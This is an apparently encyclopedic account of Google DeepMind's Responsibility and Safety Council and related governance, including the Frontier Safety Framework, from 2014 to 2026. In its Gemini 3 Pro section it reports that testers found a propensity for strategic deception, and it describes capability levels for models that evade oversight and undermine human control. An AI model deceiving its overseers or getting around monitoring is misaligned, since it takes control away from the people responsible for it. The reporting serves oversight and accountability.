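# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council: Chairs, Membership and Remit

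## How DeepMind came to have an internal review council, 2014 to 2023

The Responsibility and Safety Council is a group of senior leaders at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. It reviews the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, the rules Google published for its AI work in 2018, and advises on whether work should go ahead. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, as of February 2025, Google DeepMind called the council a "longstanding internal review group" and named Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, then vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs. A separate body, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Google has published little else about the Responsibility and Safety Council, so any account of its early history has to rely on blog posts by people who ran it and press reports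 on the boards and panels that preceded it.

### The laboratory, its principles and its reviews

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Google, which already had an AI laboratory called Google Brain, bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged the two in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The merger changed what internal reviewers had to look at, because DeepMind had been mostly a research laboratory and the merged organisation builds Google's main commercial models.

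The AI Principles of 2018 came from Google, not from DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a statement the company wrote at the British government's request, reproduces them. Seven are aims: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, answer to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. Four are exclusions. Google said it would not pursue AI that causes overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, or technology whose purpose breaches international law and human rights. (Google revised the list in 2025.)

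The first exclusion lets Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Applying that rule requires someone to weigh the benefits and risks of each project, which is the practical case for having a review body.

By October 2023, the review process worked roughly as follows, according to the company. A staff team worked with researchers to find out whether a proposed model or update posed ethical or safety risks. If it might pose such risks, the team and the developers wrote a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment, which set out the specific risks and benefits, how they might arise and what the developers planned to do about them. They updated it as the model developed. Leading models also went through tests, which for the language models then in use covered content safety, fairness and inclusion. The council used the assessment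 and test results to recommend whether development or deployment should continue and under what conditions.

A year later, in *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on one of its image generators, Google DeepMind wrote that the council reviews a model before launch "to make release decisions". This doesn't quite match the earlier description of the council as making recommendations, which would leave the decision to someone else. The same report mentions separate safety reviews for each application that uses a model, so the council's review was not the only check before a product reached the public.

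### The ethics board of 2014

DeepMind's first attempt at oversight was more ambitious than an internal review group. By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy the company. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise et al., 2023), reports that the founders set two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher writing in Transformer, quotes Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement barred the use of anything from DeepMind for "military or intelligence purposes".

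The second condition apparently went into a contract. Hal Hodson profiled the company for The Economist's magazine 1843 (Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*). According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale that kept Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The only source for the agreement's existence is one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

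The board's membership is still mostly unknown. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about it repeatedly after the acquisition. By January 2017 the newspaper had received one answer on the record, and DeepMind would not confirm even that the board had officially met, according to a Guardian article reproduced in the blog post *deep mind* (2018). The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, both attended, which is hard to reconcile with describing the board as independent.

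Suleyman gave the fullest public description of the board in October 2017, when he told Wired UK, in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, that it had some external members and had been "reasonably successful". Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* adds, from the same interview, that the board concentrated on AGI, which Suleyman put 10 to 30 years away. If that is right, the board had great power over AGI, which did not exist, but no evident role in DeepMind's work at the time.

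It is unclear how the 2014 board ended. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure and more control over their research. Google ended those talks in April 2021, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Verge noted that the Journal did not say what had happened to the board, but did report that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a separate body staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would now oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind replied that it still had "operational autonomy".

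### Outside reviewers and an ethics research unit

DeepMind's hospital work raised the sort of present-day problem that a board for AGI would miss. In 2015 the company made a deal with three London hospitals and processed the medical data of 1.6 million patients. The UK's data regulator ruled the deal illegal in 2017 because DeepMind had not told the patients about it, according to The Verge's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017). DeepMind admitted it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its data rules, and hired new independent ethical reviewers for future deals.

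DeepMind already had some outside scrutiny by the time of the ruling. Quartz reports that the company set up a panel of nine independent experts in February 2016 to review its work with the National Health Service. The panel was formed after the hospital deal, so it could not have prevented it. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* repeats the Journal's explanation that the panel had faced persistent disputes over its effectiveness.

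Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* pointed out that this was the second outside body Google had lost in a month. The first was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google had created to advise on AI across the company under the 2018 principles. Critics objected to several of its members, and on 4 April Google cancelled it in a note at the top of *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying it "can't function as we wanted".

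DeepMind Ethics & Society, by contrast, was a research unit with no power to review anything. Its co-leads announced it on 3 October 2017 in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017). The company expected it to grow to 25 people within about a year and to start publishing in 2018, according to the International Business Times. Its outside fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Edward Felten and the climate campaigner Christiana Figueres, according to Gizmodo. The Verge reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with DeepMind's product staff but have no involvement in the products themselves. It is less clear when the unit ended, and Ibrahim's 2022 essay on how DeepMind handled ethics, discussed below, does not mention it.

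### A group without a name

Lila Ibrahim became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in April 2018. Hassabis (2018), in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*, introduced her as a former Intel chip designer who went on to run its emerging markets product group, work as chief of staff to the investor John Doerr, and then serve as chief operating officer of Coursera, an online education company. She treated ethics as partly an organisational problem.

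Four years later, Ibrahim (2022) wrote in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that one of her first initiatives was to formalise a leadership group from several disciplines that advised on the risks and social impact of DeepMind's research. She gave the group no name and no specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted its members to talk candidly first.

This is probably the start of the council, and the dates fit. Google DeepMind wrote in its October 2023 statement that the council had held regular review meetings for "more than five years", so the first took place no later than October 2018. Ibrahim was appointed in April of that year. If her group and the council are the same body, it was formally set up between those two months, around the time Google published the AI Principles in June. But Ibrahim also wrote of "evolving" DeepMind's ethical governance,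 which implies that it already existed in some looser form. An informal group may well have met before she arrived.

Helen King's role in these early years is much harder to trace. She appears as co-chair on the February 2025 web page, but the company's 2023 description of the council lists no chairs.

### The review of AlphaFold

The best-documented early review concerns AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues described it in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (September 2022). By then the review group was called the Institutional Review Committee. It met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations, and its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff. They could suggest changing or slowing a line of research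 and flag a project for outside consultation.

DeepMind began to consider AlphaFold's effects while preparing for a 2020 assessment in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have only just worked out. It asked how the system could speed up biology, what might go wrong, and how the company should share it. DeepMind lacked the expertise to answer much of this, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

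One concern was that a tool that helps people understand proteins might also help them use proteins to do harm. DeepMind concluded from the consultations that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained, but that future systems would need a new assessment. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access.

AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, and DeepMind had considered leaving out the predictions with low scores. The specialists also persuaded it to keep these and advised on how to present them clearly. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that including them is useful because low confidence is a good sign that a protein is disordered, with no fixed shape to predict.

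The specialists also warned that a free tool might still widen gaps between well-funded and poorly funded fields and pressed DeepMind to give hands-on help to people working on neglected tropical diseases.

The committee then "endorsed" a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in Nature with open source code. It also built a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. The database first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to over 200 million structures, and it clearly labelled high and low confidence. DeepMind also partnered with groups working on neglected diseases and on enzymes that break down plastic.

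This is good evidence that DeepMind consulted widely and that the consultation changed the release, but weaker evidence about the committee. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues credit the outside specialists with the decision to keep the low-confidence predictions, and attribute only an endorsement to the committee. They don't report what its members disagreed about, or whether it could have refused. The account also comes partly from Ibrahim, one of its five authors, who had set up the leadership group. AlphaFold was an easy project to be open about, because it was a major scientific success and most of the advice favoured release. The company also described it as more complex than most of its research.

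### From committee to council

The older name still appeared shortly after the merger. In June 2023, after interviewing Ibrahim, TNW described "an internal review committee" with much the same mix of members. By October, Google DeepMind was using the name Responsibility and Safety Council.

The committee and the council appear to have been the same body. In 2022 DeepMind introduced the committee as a way to help its teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm", and it later used the same phrase and almost the same list of things to review when introducing the council on its web page. The claim of more than five years of meetings also makes little sense for a body created in 2023.

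However, the 2022 committee had rotating experts, while the 2023 council had rotating senior leaders. DeepMind had also presented the committee alongside its own Operating Principles, which it called consistent with Google's, but it described the council's job as upholding the AI Principles. One would expect both changes after a merger that drew DeepMind closer to its parent, and Ibrahim had already called her original body a "leadership group" in 2022. Most likely, a single group met from 2018, first without a name, then as the committee and finally as the council. But none of these documents mentions a renaming, and they would look much the same if a new council had taken over the committee's work and counted the committee's meetings as its own.

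## The council's remit, the AGI Safety Council and the Frontier Safety Framework, 2023 to 2025

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the council "evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against our AI Principles" and advises and partners with research and product teams on the company's "highest impact work". *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a set of company slides by Belias from September 2024, uses the same words. This remit extends beyond commercial models to research that may never become a product and to work with outside partners. But the wording describes a reviewer's role and does not give the council the power to stop anything.

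### Advice or decisions

Google DeepMind has been inconsistent about how much the council's view counts when a model is ready for release. It described the council as making recommendations in October 2023, but as making release decisions in *Imagen 3* in August 2024. In July 2025, the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) returned to the weaker description, calling the council "our governance body" but saying that it "informs release decisions". Three months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card (a public summary of its tests and limits).

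According to the same report, the council reviews the first ethics and safety assessments of any new capabilities during a model's development and gives the developers feedback. Later it looks at the results of "assurance evaluations", tests that staff outside the development team run on data kept from the developers. Before the first Gemini release, the council prepared to read these results by meeting to learn about the tests, according to Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. That was sensible, but it also suggests how much the council depends on the staff who design the tests and present the findings.

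Weidinger and colleagues, nearly all of them Google DeepMind employees, wrote that part of the council's role, and of the AGI Safety Council's, is to "steer and request work in safety-critical areas". Reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias, and researchers then developed tests for image-to-text and video-to-text models. Google DeepMind also called the council a catalyst for SynthID, the company's tool for watermarking AI-generated content. None of these descriptions mentions a project that the council stopped, or explains what happens when a team or an executive disagrees with it.

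Google also had reviewers outside the council. In October 2023, a central Google team carried out ethics reviews of new AI before launch, and a Responsible AI Council that included senior executives assessed "novel and high-risk issues". A Google DeepMind model intended for a Google product could presumably satisfy the laboratory's council and still face an objection from one of these Google bodies.

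The most likely reading is that the council advises and someone else gives final approval. *Imagen 3* is the exception, but even its sentence could mean that the council's review informs a decision others make.

### Members and procedure

Ibrahim and King are the only members these documents identify. In October 2023 Google DeepMind described the council as a rotating set of its senior leaders, "designed to be representative across teams and functions". Six months later Weidinger and colleagues called it a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. Under both descriptions, all the members come from inside the company. The documents don't state how many seats the council has, how long members serve or who picks them. They also don't cover quorum or voting, and they include no minutes or record of the council's recommendations.

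*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2 April 2025) gives co-chair King's title as senior director of responsibility. The company's web page lists her as a vice president, as does a copy from March 2026. She was probably promoted between those dates, so in February 2025 she was most likely still a senior director.

### The AGI Safety Council

The AGI Safety Council became publicly known later. Google DeepMind did not include it in an October 2023 list of the bodies and teams that review its models. The earliest mention is in an April 2024 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which cites a 2023 company web page for both councils. That page may have been edited since, so the citation is only weak evidence that the AGI Safety Council existed by the end of 2023.

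Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. According to Belias's slides, its task is to protect the company's work against "extreme risks that could arise from powerful AGI systems in the future". Dragan and three colleagues, including Legg, write that the council analyses AGI risk and best practices and recommends safety measures.

Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI Safety Manager to run the operations of the AGI Safety Council, which was concerned with extreme risks, and to write analyses and reports for its decisions. The advertisement gives no year, but its deadline of Monday 6 May fits 2024. The manager would be the "first operational hire supporting the AGI Safety Council" and would help define its role and "mode of operation". The council's members may have been meeting and taking advice from researchers for months by then, but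 the advertisement suggests that in the spring of 2024 it had no operational staff of its own and was still working out how to function.

The post was in the Responsible Development and Innovation team. In October 2023 the same team was helping developers with the assessments that go to the Responsibility and Safety Council. The two councils therefore seem to have relied on some of the same staff.

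On paper, the two councils divide the work by subject and time. The Responsibility and Safety Council applies the AI Principles to the company's current work and covers every kind of harm. The AGI Safety Council considers extreme risks from future systems, whether from misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) or wider effects on society. Their stated powers are similar, since both mostly make recommendations.

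The division between the two councils is less clear in practice. Dragan and colleagues wrote that they work together to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. A commercial model that becomes good at hacking is also both a current product and a possible source of extreme harm. Google DeepMind wrote the Frontier Safety Framework for models like that.

### From a test result to an approval

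Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the first version of the framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. They thought that models at the time could not pose the risks it covers, and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025.

The framework's central term is the critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.0, for example, a model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

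In its developed form the process works like this:

1. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. These tests have an alert threshold, which the model should cross before it reaches the level itself.
2. If the model crosses the threshold, staff analyse the risk, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. If the model is still far from the level, the plan may only add more tests. Most plans involve better security for the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to run a stolen copy) and safeguards against misuse.
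3. If the model reaches the level, developers write a safety case, which argues that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
4. A governance body reviews the safety case, and the release goes ahead only if that body finds it adequate.

The reviewers have a lot of room for judgement, so it matters a great deal who they are. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) allows a safety case to consider how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried similar misuse. A safety case can also treat a release as adding less risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for any single release, but a company that relies on it can lower its standard whenever a competitor does.

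### Who approves

In October 2023, while it was still designing the framework, Google DeepMind described a possible scheme for giving each frontier model a risk category and matching safeguards before training. Developers who later wanted to relax those safeguards could submit the model to an expert committee, which would review the evidence and adjust the category if appropriate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) mentions no such committee in its main text. It was fairly specific about testing, which the company aimed to repeat with every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but it did not cover approval. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is the only one of the three versions to name the councils.

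| Version | Who approves a response plan | Who approves release at a critical capability level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No approver mentioned | No approver mentioned |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council | "the appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No approver mentioned | "the appropriate governance function" |

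Version 2.0 uses the words "reviewed and approved" for response plans, which is the clearest formal power that any of these documents gives the Responsibility and Safety Council. However, "such as" makes the councils examples, and "and/or" allows one body to act without the others. Google could have followed the text exactly by having the Trust & Compliance Council alone approve every plan.

A response plan is also different from a release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied version 2.0, was no more specific about releases than the framework itself.

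Version 2.0 gave the AGI Safety Council one task of its own, a periodic review of how the company was implementing the framework. The framework also let the council approve some plans, but two months later Dragan and colleagues described it only as making recommendations.

King co-wrote the posts that introduced versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework, and the company listed her among the leaders of the work on version 2.0. By April 2025, she was both a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council and one of the framework's main architects. This probably helped the council understand the rules, but it also made the council a less independent check on them.

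Version 3.0 removed the councils' names and the requirement that anyone approve a response plan. The document gives no reason for either change. Google DeepMind may have wanted to be able to reassign the councils' role without rewriting the framework, but this is a guess. The names are also absent from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 of April 2026, whose governance section identifies no body.

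The framework is also vague about checks on the company itself. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind assesses at least once a year whether it has kept to the framework, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment from December 2025, gave the company 10% for internal audit because it had not specified which body does this or how that body stays independent.

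Version 3.0 was stricter in other respects. It required approval of the safety case before any external deployment, whereas version 2.0 had required it only before general release. Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company was also extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research, because such use can be dangerous even if the company never releases the model.

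The wording on pauses, however, became weaker. Under version 1.0, if a model crossed the warning mark before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. The passage on response plans in version 3.0 doesn't mention one, although the company still needs an adequate safety case before releasing a model at a critical capability level.

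### The case of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the model's safety tests in detail.

The model came closest to trouble on cybersecurity. Staff gave it 12 hard challenges, pitched at the level of an experienced professional, and it solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. They counted a challenge as solved if any one of 75 attempts succeeded. They also counted two that the model had solved by an unintended shortcut, since experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. (Gemini 3 Pro had more tools than its predecessors, so the comparison is loose.)

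This put the model over the alert threshold. But it solved none of a second set of 13 more realistic challenges, each of which required a complete attack. Based on these preliminary results, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical capability level. Further analysis satisfied the company that it had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, but by then version 3.0 of the framework had changed the measure to one that the company considered "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The new measure may well be better, but the change means that the result isn't evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is less capable in this area than the earlier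 model. The company kept its precautionary safeguards.

Outside testers also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. It solved one of four challenges on stealth and three of 11 on situational awareness.

The report does not identify who weighed all this and accepted the remaining risk. It says that "we deemed" the model acceptable for deployment, and that the decision to launch "was reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". It does name the research ethics committee that approved a 610-participant study of whether the model could manipulate people, and adds that outside academics chair and staff that committee.

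Version 3.0 of the framework did not require any governance body to approve the launch of Gemini 3 Pro. Under version 2.0, a cybersecurity alert meant that bodies such as the two councils had to approve a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off that alert while version 2.0 was in force, so some body should have approved a plan, but the report doesn't identify it. Under version 3.0 the alert no longer required anyone's approval, and Gemini 3 Pro did not need a safety case because it had reached no critical capability level. Google approved the launch through its internal processes instead. Google (2026) later wrote that experts review its AI launches, guided by the AI Principles, to confirm that they meet its responsibility standards. The Responsibility and Safety Council may well have reviewed the model under its ordinary remit, as it did with Gemini 2.5, but the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't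 mention it.

### The new AI Principles

The Responsibility and Safety Council applies Google's AI Principles, which changed on 4 February 2025, the day version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework came out. Google replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter set under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It dropped the list of exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance.

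The council's work changed, although the description of its remit did not. Under the old principles, if a project's main purpose was to injure people, a reviewer could reject it without weighing its benefits. Under the new ones, the reviewer has to ask whether the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and whether the project has appropriate human oversight and respects widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A weapons project could pass or fail that test, depending on the judgement of people whom Google mostly does not name.

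Belias's slides, from five months before the revision, also mention Google DeepMind's "pledges against using our technologies for lethal autonomous weapons". Those pledges were separate from the AI Principles, so the revision did not by itself cancel them, but the council's published remit refers only to the principles.

Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's reasons on its blog. They argued that AI had changed greatly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They also said democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that protects people and supports national security.

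Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and said this showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Google could answer that the new text still refers to human rights and international law. But the objection carries some weight for an internal council, because its members can only hold projects to the principles Google has at the time.

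## New posts, new forums and the move of the responsibility team in 2026

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), which describes how the company tries to develop AI responsibly, states that model launches go to "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". This forum is separate from the Responsibility and Safety Council.

### The Launch Review forum

Before Google launches a product built on one of its models, a central group of experts reviews the risks, and some kinds of application have their own launch forums. So while a new version of Gemini needs the laboratory forum's approval, a product that uses it, such as the browsing agent in Chrome, goes through a separate review.

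Google's report describes its AI governance without mentioning the Responsibility and Safety Council or the AGI Safety Council, even though the Gemini 2.5 technical report had called the Responsibility and Safety Council "our governance body" only seven months earlier. AI Magazine (2026) credits the foreword to Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, and Helen King, co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, but the PDF carries only Richardson's name.

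The simplest explanation is that the council advises, as most of its earlier descriptions suggest, and the forum decides. That would also explain how Google approved the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, for which it did not name the internal processes it used. But the forum may have taken over the council's work on releases and left it with research and collaborations. Google DeepMind's website still described the council's remit in the same words in March, so the company probably hadn't abolished it, though the page is weak evidence of what the council was doing that month.

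Google doesn't list the forum's members in the report. It also doesn't say when the forum began meeting or whether the forum can approve a model over the council's objections.

### The AGI Futures Council

The February report also describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI.

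Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council works inside the laboratory, while the similarly named AGI Futures Council sits above the laboratory and deals mostly with strategy, such as how to spread the benefits of AGI, which ambitious scientific projects to support, and how to align national and international standards. The AGI Futures Council also covers technical safety and security, where the two councils' work overlaps. Google does not say whether the AGI Safety Council reports to the AGI Futures Council.

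The AGI Futures Council can only make recommendations, whereas the ethics board of 2014 was reportedly meant to control any AGI that DeepMind created. The new council's members are Google's own managers and Alphabet's directors. Because those directors have real power over the company through their seats on Alphabet's board, advice that persuades them may count for more than advice from a panel of staff.

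### Who chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council

Lila Ibrahim became chief AI readiness officer early in 2026, but a copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page stored on 12 March still lists her as chief operating officer and as the council's co-chair with King. Either the company had not updated the page or her new job had not yet started.

This makes the page an unreliable source for the chairs as well, because if the company had not corrected Ibrahim's job title, it may not have corrected her place on the council either. But she could have kept the chair in her new post, since none of the company's descriptions makes chairing the council part of the chief operating officer's job. There is less doubt about King, whom AI Magazine's May issue still described as vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind.

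The March 2026 copy is the latest known dated statement of who chairs the council. In it, Google DeepMind listed Ibrahim and King as co-chairs and Legg as leader of the AGI Safety Council. It does not show who held those posts in December, after a year in which the laboratory changed its head and Google reorganised the staff around King.

### Version 3.1 of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. Its main addition is the tracked capability level, which is set lower than a critical capability level. The harm at stake at a tracked level is "significant but not severe". There are two of them so far:

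- A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.
- A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when it understands its own deployment well enough, and can get around basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

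Tracked levels matter for governance because they trigger approval sooner. Version 3.0 required approval only at a critical level. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches a tracked level also needs approval before external release, based on an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but it does not need a safety case. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the earlier borderline case on these weapons risks, might have needed approval under this rule.

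Google DeepMind lists a "description of our internal governance structure" among the changes in version 3.1. The description, in section 4.1, is three sentences long. In it, the company says it has a "well-established and comprehensive" structure for putting the framework into practice, with responsibilities for assessing and reducing risks clearly defined at all levels of the organisation. It says the arrangements include legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. The section names no council, forum, committee or post, so a reader can't tell who conducts the safety review or who receives escalated problems.

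Other parts of the framework do assign decisions, though only to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". This body has several jobs:

- It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases a model at a tracked or critical level. For risks from misalignment and from automated AI research, it also decides before high-risk uses inside Google, such as building internal security infrastructure.
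- It can let a small release, for example to a few trusted testers, go ahead without the full assessment of the model's capabilities.
- It reviews important changes to a safety case after release.

Separately, unnamed corporate governance bodies review each update of the framework and, as under version 3.0, the company's yearly check on its own compliance.

The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate for the first of these jobs. Google had named it as the approver of model releases only two months earlier and could easily have done so again. But approving releases wouldn't necessarily cover high-risk internal use, which another body may handle. The Responsibility and Safety Council could fit any of the jobs, but version 3.1 doesn't assign it one. Google DeepMind's web page on the framework, which listed version 3.1 as the latest in late July, did not name a governance body either.

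Response plans still do not require approval. If a model crosses an alert threshold but staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, the plan may include changing the threshold. That can be sensible, because a threshold that triggers an alert too early is not much use, but an independent reviewer would be most valuable for this kind of decision.

### A new head for Google DeepMind

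On 5 August Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind as senior vice president. He had been the laboratory's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would report to him and oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.

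Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest.

Kavukcuoglu knew the laboratory's review process, as he was the first-named author of its 2022 account of the AlphaFold review. But his new job also made him responsible for releasing Gemini models and products when Google was under pressure to release them faster. Axios described the company as struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed the laboratory's troubles on those three problems. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google's co-founder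 Sergey Brin had been trying to motivate staff. Pichai wrote that the laboratory had to keep moving "fast and with clear purpose".

None of this shows that anyone skipped or shortened a safety review. But it matters for a council that mostly gives advice, because its influence depends on how willing the laboratory's leaders are to accept delays. The August announcement changed the most senior of those leaders and perhaps some of the council's members, who in 2023 came from the laboratory's senior leadership.

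### The responsibility team goes to global affairs

Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the laboratory's responsibility team, about 90 people led by King, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo, who had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September.

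The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account of the Journal's report, some members feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, but Google refused.

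Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google's February report describes testing by other groups, including a team that ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, attacking models to find content that breaks Google's rules, and a newer team that tests AI agents. If the responsibility staff work more closely with such groups, they may well find problems that each would miss alone. But working with other testers doesn't answer the complaint about access to Gemini's developers, because testers need to know what a model can do and how its makers are changing it, and other testers can't always tell them.

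It is less clear that the staff are right to worry about the team's independence. While the team was in the laboratory, it worked in the same organisation as the people who build Gemini and want to release it. A tester who no longer answers to the head of that organisation might find it easier to report a bad result. But Google moved the team to global affairs, which argues the company's case to governments, and a finding that a chatbot harms some of its users would be awkward for a division that lobbies on AI rules. A compliance or audit office that reported to Alphabet's board would give the team distance from the developers without that conflict.

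Neither Shopifreaks nor Blueprint for Free Speech mentions the Responsibility and Safety Council, so it is unclear whether the council moved too. There is no strong reason to think it did, since its members could keep meeting whatever happened to the staff. The move could still affect the council in at least two ways.

The council relies on others to identify and describe the risks it considers. The staff who helped write its assessments probably belonged to the responsibility team. If so, the council's main source of information is now a group in global affairs. Approvals under the framework also depend on testers, because a test for biological or chemical risks can determine whether a model has reached a tracked level and needs approval. If testers saw less of a model, or saw it later, any approver would have less information.

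Second, King, one of the council's two last known chairs, may have moved with her team. If she did and stayed on as chair, she would be working in the division that runs Google's lobbying while co-chairing a review group for a laboratory she no longer belonged to. She might equally have given up the chair.

All three accounts of the move date from late August, before it was due to happen. They are good evidence that Google had decided on it and that some staff objected, but they can't show whether the team lost access to Gemini's developers.

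### Two earlier arrangements

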